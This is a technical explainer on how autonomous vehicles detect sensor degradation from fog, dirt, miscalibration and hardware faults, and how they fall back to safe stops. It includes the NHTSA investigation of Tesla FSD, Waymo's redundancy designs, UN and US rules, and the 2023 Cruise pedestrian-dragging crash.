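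### Estimating fog and rain from the sensors' own data

The vehicle has to distinguish fog from dirt because washing doesn't help in fog, and because fog affects all the cameras and lidars at once. One way is to measure how quickly contrast falls with distance. Lane markings are convenient for this, since the same paint appears both near the vehicle and far from it. Under the fog formula given earlier, the difference in brightness between the paint and the asphalt shrinks by a factor of exp(−σd). Measurements at two distances, d₁ and d₂, therefore give the extinction coefficient:

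σ = ln(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ (d₂ − d₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the brightness differences at the two distances. If the difference is 40 units at 10 meters and 12 units at 30 meters, σ is about 0.06 per meter, so visibility is about 50 meters.

A film of dirt on the lens weakens the contrast of near and far road markings by roughly the same factor, which cancels out when one contrast is divided by the other. This method can therefore distinguish fog from a dirty lens, while a simple measure of contrast can't. The result is wrong if the distant markings are more worn than the near ones, and the method doesn't work on a road without markings.

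Software can also estimate visibility from lidar data by counting the faint points that fog droplets produce in air that should be empty. The conversion from count to visibility has to suit the particular lidar, and this check would give no fog warning with a lidar model that almost never reports such points.

Raindrops tend to produce isolated points that disappear by the next scan, whereas a real object reappears in about the same place. Steam from a manhole can look like fog. Both methods measure only the air that the sensors are already looking through, so a vehicle approaching a fog bank may measure clear air until it is close to the edge.

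### Comparing sensors with each other and with a map

A sensor can be clean, pass its self-tests and still be wrong. Engineers look for such errors by comparing a measurement with a value calculated from other data, a method called analytical redundancy. For example, if the wheels have turned far enough to move the vehicle 2.5 meters since the last lidar scan, a parked car straight ahead should be 2.5 meters closer in the new scan.

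The mismatch formula used in sensor fusion can also compare two sensors. If the camera software puts a car at 52 meters with a standard deviation of 2 meters and the lidar software puts it at 44 meters with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, the mismatch is about 3.9, above the threshold of 3. One such result may only mean that the two sensors detected different cars. If the lidar distance is 8 meters shorter for many cars in a row, a sensor fault is much more likely.

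This comparison requires overlapping fields of view, so it probably works best close to the vehicle, where the most sensors overlap.

A vehicle can use a detailed map to test its lidar without relying on a second sensor. The map shows where poles, signs and walls should be, and the software checks whether the lidar detects them. One missing pole is weak evidence of a fault, because a truck may be blocking the view or a road crew may have removed the pole, so a count over many poles is more reliable.

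Suppose a healthy lidar finds 95% of mapped poles, a degraded one finds 60%, and each pole is an independent test. If the software raises an alarm when the lidar misses at least 5 of the last 20 poles, it will detect the degraded lidar about 95% of the time and give a false alarm for a healthy one about 0.3% of the time. But if the poles are 30 meters apart, the vehicle must drive 600 meters to pass 20 of them. The check therefore suits slow deterioration, such as a fading laser, but is much too slow for a sudden failure.

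Comparing sensor data with a map also fails if the vehicle is wrong about its own position, because every landmark will then seem to have moved. If landmarks don't appear where the map places them, the cause may therefore be a positioning error, an outdated map or a faulty sensor.

### Checking calibration while driving

Calibration data record where each sensor sits on the vehicle and which way it points. Possenti and colleagues cite research on detecting calibration drift caused by vibration and heat while a vehicle is in use. If a camera has turned by 1 degree, a pedestrian 50 meters away appears about 0.9 meters to one side of their true position, which could make someone on the sidewalk appear to be in the road, or the reverse.

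During driving, an online calibration check can project lidar points onto the camera image and measure whether edges in the point cloud line up with edges in the image. The software then tries small rotations. If the same rotation keeps improving the fit, one sensor has probably turned by that angle, and the software can correct for it or request a repair.

This check needs a scene with clear edges, because on an empty plain almost any angle fits equally well. It also shows only that the camera and lidar have moved relative to each other, not which one moved. If the lidar has turned and the software adjusts the camera's calibration to match, the two sensors will agree again but both will be misaligned with the vehicle.

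Timing errors can look like calibration errors. If the camera's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the lidar's, a car crossing at 15 meters per second appears 0.75 meters out of place. The timing error disappears when nothing is moving, but the error from a bent mount remains, so a check at a red light can help distinguish them.

### Finding out which sensor is wrong

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Engineers call a fault detectable if it changes the result of at least one check, and diagnosable if the pattern of results differs from the pattern for every other fault. The patterns for three sensors that measure the same distance are:

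| Comparison | Camera wrong | Lidar wrong | Radar wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Camera and radar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Lidar and radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

A vehicle with only a camera and a lidar can make only the comparison in the first row, where a camera fault and a lidar fault look the same. Adding radar gives each fault a different pattern of disagreement. In the earlier example, a radar reading of 51.7 meters would agree with the camera's 52 and disagree with the lidar's 44, which would suggest that the lidar is at fault.

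The table applies only when a single sensor is wrong. If fog hides a car from both the camera and the lidar, only the radar detects it, which is the same pattern as a faulty radar reporting a car that isn't there. A vehicle that followed the majority would discard the only correct reading. Faults with a shared cause therefore cause errors in diagnosing sensors as well as in detecting what is on the road.

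When sensors disagree, other checks can help show which one is wrong. If the contrast of the lane markings indicates thick fog, the software has a reason to trust the radar over the camera and lidar. A self-test may also have found a fault in one of the sensors. The vehicle can slow down before it knows which sensor is wrong, because the obstacle might be real. It needs the diagnosis mainly to decide how to drive afterwards, and the repair shop needs it to know what to replace.

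Some researchers simplify the problem by assuming that one sensor is always right. Possenti and colleagues describe an experimental method from Jin and colleagues that classifies faults injected into camera and lidar data, using radar as a fault-free reference. It combines analytical redundancy with measures of data complexity. Treating radar as fault-free is reasonable for testing a diagnosis method, but a real radar can have a muddy cover or detect objects that aren't there. The method also classifies faults using a predefined list, so it could mislabel a new kind of fault.

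### How quickly detection has to work

The time allowed for detecting a fault depends on how soon the fault could cause harm. ISO 26262 calls the shortest such time the fault-tolerant time interval. The vehicle is safe if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the hazard

If a sensor fault goes undetected for 2 seconds, a vehicle moving at 25 meters per second travels 50 meters before it can respond. Suppose the forward sensors fail just as the vehicle comes within 100 meters of a broken-down car. Braking at 5 meters per second squared, the vehicle needs 62.5 meters to stop, which leaves 37.5 meters, or 1.5 seconds, to detect the failure and begin braking. If detection takes 2 seconds, the vehicle hits the car at about 11 meters per second (40 km/h), even if it then brakes immediately.

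At half the speed, the vehicle needs only about 16 meters to stop, and the time available rises from 1.5 seconds to almost 7. Slowing down as soon as a problem seems possible therefore gives slower checks time to finish.

If another sensor still covers the same area, the deadline for detecting the fault is the time until that sensor fails too, which may be hours or days away. Even so, by the earlier formula for two independent channels, finding and repairing a failure within one hour instead of 100 makes it 100 times rarer for both to be down together. A slow check against mapped landmarks is adequate, and so is an inspection at the depot, though inspecting only once a day loses some of the benefit.

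### False alarms

Fast checks tend to raise false alarms. If a blockage check examines 10 images a second and wrongly reports dirt in 1 clean image in 1,000, it raises 36 false alarms an hour for each camera, or 468 for a vehicle with 13 cameras. Requiring dirt in at least 3 of the last 5 images reduces this to about one false alarm per camera every 2,800 hours, provided the errors are independent. A check that recognizes dirt in 90% of dirty images will still detect it within the first half second about 99% of the time.

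In practice, the errors are correlated. Low sun that causes an error in one image will still be there in the next, so the improvement is much smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. Waiting longer helps with a flash of reflected light but not with ten minutes of driving toward the sunset.

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a camera is degraded for 1 minute in every 1,000, and a check detects 95% of the degraded minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. In a million minutes, the check detects 950 degraded minutes and raises about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and how often the problem occurs.

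A false alarm that triggers a wash wastes some fluid, but one that stops the vehicle can cause a collision. Designers can therefore set a low threshold for washing the sensor and a higher one for stopping.

### A catalog of faults for testing

Detectors need examples of faults to find, and serious faults are rare in ordinary driving. Possenti and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano in Italy, published a fault taxonomy and a free software toolkit in November 2026 to address this. The taxonomy has five categories:

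- Hardware faults come from damage, aging or electrical malfunction inside the sensor.
- Environmental faults come from outside conditions, such as fog, glare or interference.
- Calibration faults are errors in a sensor's position, direction or measuring scale.
- Software faults occur in the sensor's own processing or in the timing of its data.
- Synergistic faults are combinations of the others.

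An example of a synergistic fault would be a cracked camera seal that does no harm until moisture condenses behind it on a cold, damp morning. The cracked camera might pass every test in milder weather, and so might an undamaged camera on that morning. ISO 26262 would cover the crack and ISO 21448 the weather, so engineers who analyzed the two separately could overlook the combination.

The toolkit alters recorded sensor data to imitate the symptoms of these faults. It has 94 routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each fault can appear at four levels of severity and in bursts (unbroken runs of faulty frames). The toolkit labels every frame with the category and severity of the fault and the part of the sensor it affects. Researchers can therefore run a detector on the altered data and measure how many faulty frames it finds, how many good frames it flags, and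 how long it takes to respond once a burst starts.

Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the routines on Boreas, a public collection of recorded drives, with pictures of how each type of fault changes the data. The pictures don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any method. The toolkit also doesn't measure how often each fault occurs on the road. A detector that recognized 90 of the 94 simulated faults might still do badly if the other four were the most common.

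Imitated faults may also be easier to detect than real ones. Software that adds mud to an image leaves small traces of its own, and a neural network could learn to recognize those traces instead of the mud. A recording also doesn't change in response to what the vehicle does, so testing on one can show that a detector needed 2 seconds but not whether the vehicle would have stopped in time.

The toolkit is still useful because the available data are uneven. Possenti and colleagues found that public driving data sets concentrate on bad weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. They also found much less research on radar faults than on camera or lidar faults. This gap matters because radar is the main backup in fog.

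### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects that its cameras can't see the road properly. FSD is a driver assistance system, so a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA has raised concerns about the system but has not found it defective.

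FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognize poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Without radar or lidar, this software can't compare the cameras with a sensor that fog and glare affect differently, so it has to judge visibility largely from the camera images themselves.

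Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on why the company removed radar. Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. This is a serious argument for steering and braking, because false radar detections can cause needless stops, but it is weaker for fault detection. A radar too coarse to drive by can still detect a large vehicle where the cameras show an empty road, although the software would then have to work out which sensor was wrong.

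NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD in use. One killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles, and described the problem broadly as the system failing to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

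On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six incidents that may be related. The alleged defect is now more specifically the degradation detection system's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

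In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its required report on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is weak support for the update, because Tesla did not claim that it would have prevented even those three.

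According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a change to the way it processes camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Better processing may well recover detail from a bright image, but it can't recover light that fog or dust has scattered away. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

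Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't show how often the system fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The crashes also don't show how often the system detected poor visibility in time, because successful warnings rarely result in crash reports.

### The July 2026 questions and the state of the case

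NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, asks Tesla for much of the missing information in 24 numbered requests. It excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear for itself, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove. For the remaining conditions, it asks for these times:

- from when the obscured area first comes into view until the system recognizes it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to keep driving or hand over control
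- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system switches off

Together these make up most of the time budget for a supervised system, and the driver's reaction time makes up the rest. At 25 meters per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 meters before touching the brake, so an alert immediately before a crash is of little use. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognize, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

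NHTSA also wants counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detection software, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking, and whether those changes led to more misses. With these counts and the monthly mileage it requested, the agency could judge the system far better than it can from nine crashes.

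A warning also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what testing it did on their effect. A silent yellow message is easy to miss for a driver who isn't looking at the screen, although it can be sensible to soften an alert that sounds too often, since drivers learn to ignore it. NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", suggest that the system is more capable than it is.

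The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already given it to NHTSA, which now wants the related messages, test records and technical reports. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches things that cameras miss, but the document isn't public, so this is a guess from the title.

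Little of Tesla's side of the case is public either. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so there is no public version. Companies often protect technical details this way, but outsiders then cannot check how well the detection system works.

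Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. Tesla asked for six more weeks to find and compile material for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those answers to September 23. The August deadline still applied to the questions about detection times and the counts of misses and false alarms for the two software versions.

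The case appears still open as of early December 2026, with no public recall or closing decision. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, so this one would be due by about September 2027.

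## Driving on with reduced sensing, and stopping safely

When a vehicle detects that it has lost part of its sensing, braking to a halt at once is seldom the best response. A robotaxi can usually finish its trip without one rear camera, but it has to stop immediately, wherever it is, if it loses every forward sensor.

### From finishing the trip to stopping in the lane

The main responses range from continuing as planned to stopping in the lane. The losses in the table are only examples, because the right response also depends on the road.

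| Response | A loss that might call for it | What the vehicle still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | One of several overlapping cameras | Overlap that covers the lost view |
| Continue at a lower speed or on an easier route | Shorter forward range, or a poor view to one side | Every ability the new route requires |
| End the trip at a nearer safe place | Most of the side and rear sensors | Forward sensing, including traffic lights |
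| Pull over | A fault that could soon get worse | A view of the shoulder and of traffic beside and behind |
| Stop in the lane | All outside sensing, or the main computer | Brakes, steering and power |

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo (2020) describes weighing the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. After a total failure, low-level computers apply the brakes. After a milder loss, the driving software stays in control and drives the vehicle somewhere suitable, such as a side street where roadside assistance can reach it. The choice also depends on the type of road and the traffic, according to the *Waymo Safety Report* (Waymo, 2020).

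How long a vehicle can safely continue depends on what might fail next. If the remaining sensors fail on average once in 10,000 hours, and for reasons unrelated to the first failure, a 15-minute drive to the depot carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of a second failure. But slush that has just covered one camera may cover the next within minutes. A vehicle with a cracked camera lens can therefore probably drive farther than one with a dirty lens, even if both cameras are equally blinded.

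The vehicle may also have to stop when none of its equipment has failed. Waymo gives the example of a sudden snowstorm, in which the vehicle stops safely and waits until conditions improve.

### How sensing range limits speed

A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance it can sense. Suppose it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react, and then slows at a constant rate a. It covers v × t before it starts to brake. Braking takes v ÷ a seconds at an average speed of v ÷ 2, so it adds a distance of v² ÷ (2a). With a sensing range of R, the condition is:

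v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ R

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a × t

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 meters per second squared (m/s²), which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, the limits are:

| Sensing range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 40 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 100 m | 26.4 m/s (95 km/h) |

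Halving the range from 40 to 20 meters cuts the permitted speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The range depends on the object as well as the sensor. In the earlier fog example, a lidar's range for one object fell from 200 meters to about 31, which permits a speed of about 50 km/h. For a darker object with a clear-air range of only 100 meters, the range in fog is about 24 meters, which permits about 43 km/h. A designer therefore has to base the speed limit on the hardest object to detect that the vehicle must avoid, such as a person in dark clothing lying in the road.

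A vehicle also can't slow to a new speed limit instantly. Suppose its sensing range drops from 40 to 20 meters while it is traveling at 16 meters per second. It covers 8 meters before it starts to brake and another 17 while slowing to the new limit. If a broken-down car appears 20 meters ahead just after the loss, the vehicle has only 12 meters left for braking and hits the car at about 46 km/h. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to about 29 km/h. Slowing down before the range has fallen so far avoids the problem.

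The formula leaves out several things that matter on a real road:

- **Grip.** On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², a 40-meter range permits about 30 km/h instead of 58. A downhill slope also lengthens the stop.
- **Slow recognition.** The reaction time has to include the time the software takes to recognize the obstacle. If this brings the total to 1.5 seconds, the limit at 40 meters falls to about 46 km/h.
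- **Moving obstacles.** If an oncoming car might be in the same narrow lane, and its driver also needs room to stop, each vehicle can use only about half the range. A pedestrian may also step out from behind a van much closer than the range limit.
- **Missed detections.** A sensor has no sharp range limit, only a chance of detecting an object that falls with distance.

Driving slowly does not make up for a poor view to the side. A vehicle that needs 5 seconds to turn left across a lane must detect cars up to 75 meters away if they approach at 15 meters per second, and turning more slowly increases that distance. A vehicle that cannot see far enough needs another route, perhaps one with only right turns and junctions where traffic lights stop the oncoming cars.

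Slowing down on a freeway is itself dangerous. If a vehicle can safely drive at only 39 km/h and the traffic around it is moving at 100 km/h, it has to leave the freeway while it still can, even if it would never hit anything ahead of it.

### The parts that must survive a failure

A vehicle can choose a good place to stop and still be unable to get there if its steering or brakes fail. When the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually turn the wheel by force, but a driverless vehicle has nobody to do this. Waymo requires backup braking and steering on its vehicles, citing the failure rates of systems without a backup.

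Waymo currently lists these backups, which it presents alongside the Jaguar I-PACE, the older of its two robotaxi models:

- a second computer that runs all the time and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails
- separate collision-avoidance systems that monitor the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the vehicle if the main system doesn't respond
- a complete second braking system
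- a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply
- independent power sources for the critical driving systems
- two inertial measurement systems, which sense the vehicle's own motion and check each other

Waymo's 2020 safety report also lists duplicate data lines between the driving system and the vehicle's controls, so the vehicle can still pull over if one connector breaks.

The inertial systems matter most if the vehicle loses all its outside sensors. At 25 meters per second, braking at 4 m/s² takes about 6 seconds and 78 meters. During that time the vehicle can follow its lane only by combining its last known position with a stored map and its measured motion. An error of 1 degree in its heading would move it about 1.4 meters sideways by the time it stopped, enough to put it partly in the next lane. A stop from city speed is much shorter, so the error has less time to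 grow.

The separate collision-avoidance systems could catch an object that the main system's fused network misses. How much they help depends on whether they use different sensors and software, which Waymo doesn't specify. They also cover only the road ahead and behind. This suits a straight stop in the lane, but a pullover also requires a view to the side.

### Two computers with different sensors

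Waymo has patented a design in which the vehicle can lose one computer, or some of its sensors, and keep driving for a while. *Redundant Hardware System For Autonomous Vehicles* (Chi, Andrade and colleagues, 2022) describes two computers that share all the sensor data in normal driving and can divide the work, for example with one interpreting the data while the other plans the path. After an error, each computer uses only its own set of sensors, and only one computer drives.

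The two sets of sensors can differ. In an example with six radars, each computer keeps four, including the two that face forward. Cameras with automatic exposure can go to one computer, and cameras with a fixed exposure to the other. One lidar can serve both computers at half its usual vertical resolution. Each set has its own power supply with a backup battery, and an electronic fuse can separate the supplies when one develops a fault.

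With either set of radars, the vehicle might stay on the freeway in a slower lane, or switch to surface streets with fewer turns. If only the two forward-facing radars still work, it might turn on its hazard lights and choose a nearer drop-off point. A vehicle with reduced sensing might also finish its trip and then go for repair, or pull over as soon as it is safe.

Unlike Mobileye's two channels, each set in this design can include all three types of sensor. One version gives each computer a forward camera, so either could still read traffic lights.

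The disadvantage is that this design protects less well against weather, since fog would degrade the cameras and lidars in both sets. It is therefore better suited to handling faults than performance limits. The failure of any shared sensor, such as the lidar in the example, would also still affect both computers.

Waymo LLC is the applicant on the US filing and owns the Canadian patent for the same design, Chi, Andrade and colleagues' *Redundant Hardware System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), granted in September 2023. But a patent doesn't show what a company fits to its vehicles. Waymo first filed this design in December 2018, and one example has 19 cameras in a single roof assembly, more than the whole Ojai carries.

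### Driving on needs more hardware than stopping

A company's choice of response also affects which sensors the vehicle needs. In November 2026, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* tested this on a hypothetical vehicle with 18 main parts, eight of them sensors.

The vehicle initially had to keep driving after any sensor fault and retain at least 70% of the intact design's sensing performance. It failed this requirement in six cases because too little sensing remained in some direction. The largest shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in city fog after the radars had failed.

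The study then tried 32 combinations of rules in which some sensor faults led only to a controlled stop. A stop required 50% of the original performance instead of 70%. The same hardware passed under four of these combinations, including one in which camera, lidar and radar failures each led to a stop.

The difference was also large when the study removed sensors one at a time. Under the original rule, these removals caused 292 additional failures of the directional check. The number fell to 73 when the vehicle stopped in response to all five kinds of sensor fault, including dirt and misalignment.

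All the study's parameters are synthetic, so these numbers don't apply to any real vehicle. The direction of the result also follows from the assumption that stopping needs less performance than driving. The study is useful because it shows that this assumption can determine whether a design passes.

The assumption is more reasonable for a stop in the lane than for a pullover, which can require a better view to the side than ordinary driving does. The study also omits crashes during or after the stop and the cost of recovering stranded vehicles. A company that used this check alone could save money on sensors by having its vehicles stop in traffic more often.

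### What standards and laws require

SAE's J3016 defines the minimal-risk condition but sets no test for it. In an industry paper, *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium tried to relate the vehicle's behavior to its surroundings and its own condition. The terms were still causing enough confusion in December 2025 that SAE International published the *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

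The standard ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) covers stopping maneuvers for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder and gives principles for choosing between them based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic. It allows some changes of plan during the maneuver and sets minimum requirements for basic maneuvers such as a straight stop, but it doesn't cover how the vehicle detects that it needs to stop.

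A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also apply in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

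Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30. The draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object by late January 2027, six months after the notification. The global technical regulation doesn't bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country decides through its own process whether to incorporate it.

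The UN texts use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they cover when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where it does so. The manufacturer has to justify its choices in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The draft global text set no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley Austin. This flexibility makes sense for a maneuver that depends so much on the situation, but it makes a poor choice of stopping place harder to challenge.

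The annexes contain some numbers, including a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² that a draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* attaches to the fallback. The braking rate affects whether a driver behind can stop in time. Suppose a driver follows 1 second behind the vehicle at 25 meters per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the driver has to brake at about 4.8 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is easy on a dry road. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the driver has to brake at almost 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tires can provide.

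The UN reporting rules cover failures to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal, notes that they don't require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or when conflicts with other road users occur during the maneuver. The rules also don't define an unsafe place. A regulator could therefore receive few reports from a fleet that often stopped in unsafe places.

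US federal safety standards are designed mainly around human-driven vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and NHTSA oversees automated vehicles largely through investigations and recalls. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that there was no comprehensive federal regulation of automated driving. NHTSA's voluntary guidance covers 12 safety elements, including fallback. Consumer Reports (2026) has urged the agency to have companies report whether the vehicle began a fallback to a minimal-risk condition, whether a system failed, whether remote assistance was involved, and how many miles the fleet drove.

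State laws differ on whether the vehicle has to stop. Tennessee defines the minimal-risk condition as a "low-risk operating mode" in which the vehicle reaches a "reasonably safe state", according to PocketLaw's *Section 55-30-102*. California's Vehicle Code requires an automated vehicle to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and the operator can't take control. A complete stop is easier to verify than a reasonably safe state, but neither rule would have prevented the most serious known failure of a minimal-risk maneuver.

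### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her. It stopped briefly, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

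Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the robotaxi had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on its side. It was programmed to get out of traffic after a side impact, so it began to pull over.

A camera on the vehicle's left side had a view of the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The failure was in the software's interpretation, so a second camera in the same place would probably not have helped. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and checked before driving on.

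Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company estimated that such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programs would encounter such a rare event, but a fleet with the same flaw would have 2 to 20 of these collisions, on average, over 200 million miles.

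The pullover was an ordinary minimal-risk maneuver, intended to clear the lane, and it would have been sensible after a scraped door. But moving after a serious collision can kill someone, whereas staying put after a minor one blocks traffic, so the vehicle needs much stronger evidence that the way is clear before it moves.

### Pulling over or stopping in the lane

In most failures there is nobody under the vehicle and the main danger comes from the traffic behind, so the Cruise crash doesn't show that stopping in the lane is generally safer. The November 2026 design study cites research by Lee and colleagues (2024), which found that the timing of the maneuver and the stopping strategy both affect safety after a failure.

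The better choice between stopping in the lane and pulling over can change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 600 cars an hour approach in the vehicle's lane, and 1 driver in 100,000 fails to notice a stopped vehicle in time. If the vehicle stays in the lane for 20 minutes, 200 cars approach and the chance of a collision is 1 in 500. Suppose also that pulling over with reduced sensing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, and that standing on the shoulder is 20 times safer than standing in the lane, which adds another 1 in 10,000. The total risk of pulling over is then about 1 in 5,000, a tenth of the risk of staying in the lane.

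At 3 a.m., with only 30 cars an hour, the chance of a collision in the lane falls to 1 in 10,000, and pulling over is slightly riskier than stopping there. But drivers at that hour may be less likely to notice the vehicle, which would favor the shoulder again. Recovery time matters as much as traffic, because a vehicle that can drive on after one minute is exposed to far fewer cars than one that waits for a tow truck.

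The calculation also leaves out where the vehicle stops. A vehicle that stops on a railroad crossing has to move even if its sensing is poor, and one that stops in front of a fire station can delay an ambulance. Passengers who get out in a middle lane of a freeway may be in more danger than if they had stayed inside.

A vehicle can avoid some of this conflict by stopping in its lane, switching on its hazard lights and sending its camera images to a remote operator, who checks the surroundings before the vehicle pulls over. The check takes time and a working connection, and operators may be unable to keep up if many vehicles stop at once. In San Francisco, an operator who examined the left camera's image might have seen the woman's legs, but the robotaxi started moving again within moments of its first stop.

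## Weather limits, flooded roads and service pauses

A company can limit where, when and how fast its fleet drives in bad weather before any vehicle is in trouble. In light fog, for example, it might keep vehicles off freeways but let them use city streets. In thicker fog it might lower their top speed, and in the thickest it might take them off the road. Each limit temporarily narrows the operating domain.

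The benefit depends heavily on applying the limit in time. In the earlier example, two sensors both missed about 100 objects in a million, and keeping vehicles out of all dense fog made these joint misses 10,000 times rarer. If the limit works only 95% of the time, because fog sometimes arrives before the decision to apply it, about 5 joint misses in a million remain, which is only a 20-fold improvement.

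### How Waymo measures the weather

Public weather stations are usually at airports, and conditions a few kilometers away can be quite different. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) gives the example of San Francisco's airport and the Sunset, a district on the city's ocean side. Another station, on Mount Umunhum in Santa Clara County, can't detect anything below its own height of 3,553 feet above sea level, and most clouds in the Bay Area are at 1,500 to 2,500 feet.

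Waymo measures the weather with its own vehicles. It calculates the visibility around each vehicle by combining its sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility sensors. Its analysis of the sensor data is similar to the way researchers have long used lasers to measure fog, rain and dust. The software also estimates how heavy the rain or fog is, and uses the presence or absence of raindrops on the vehicle's windows to help classify the weather.

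Waymo combines these measurements into a map of fog across a city. Waymo says the map can track fog as it comes in from the Pacific and burns off later in the morning, and that its vehicles can detect drizzle that the National Weather Service's local radar misses. In 2022, Waymo was using this information to run its services in San Francisco and Phoenix.

A shared map can warn a vehicle about a fog bank that its own sensors can't detect yet, because another vehicle may already be in the fog. The map can still be out of date. If the fog is advancing at 5 meters per second and a vehicle passes only every 5 minutes, the edge can move 1.5 kilometers between measurements. The company also gets fewer measurements when most of its fleet is off the road, which is when it has to decide whether to send the vehicles out again.

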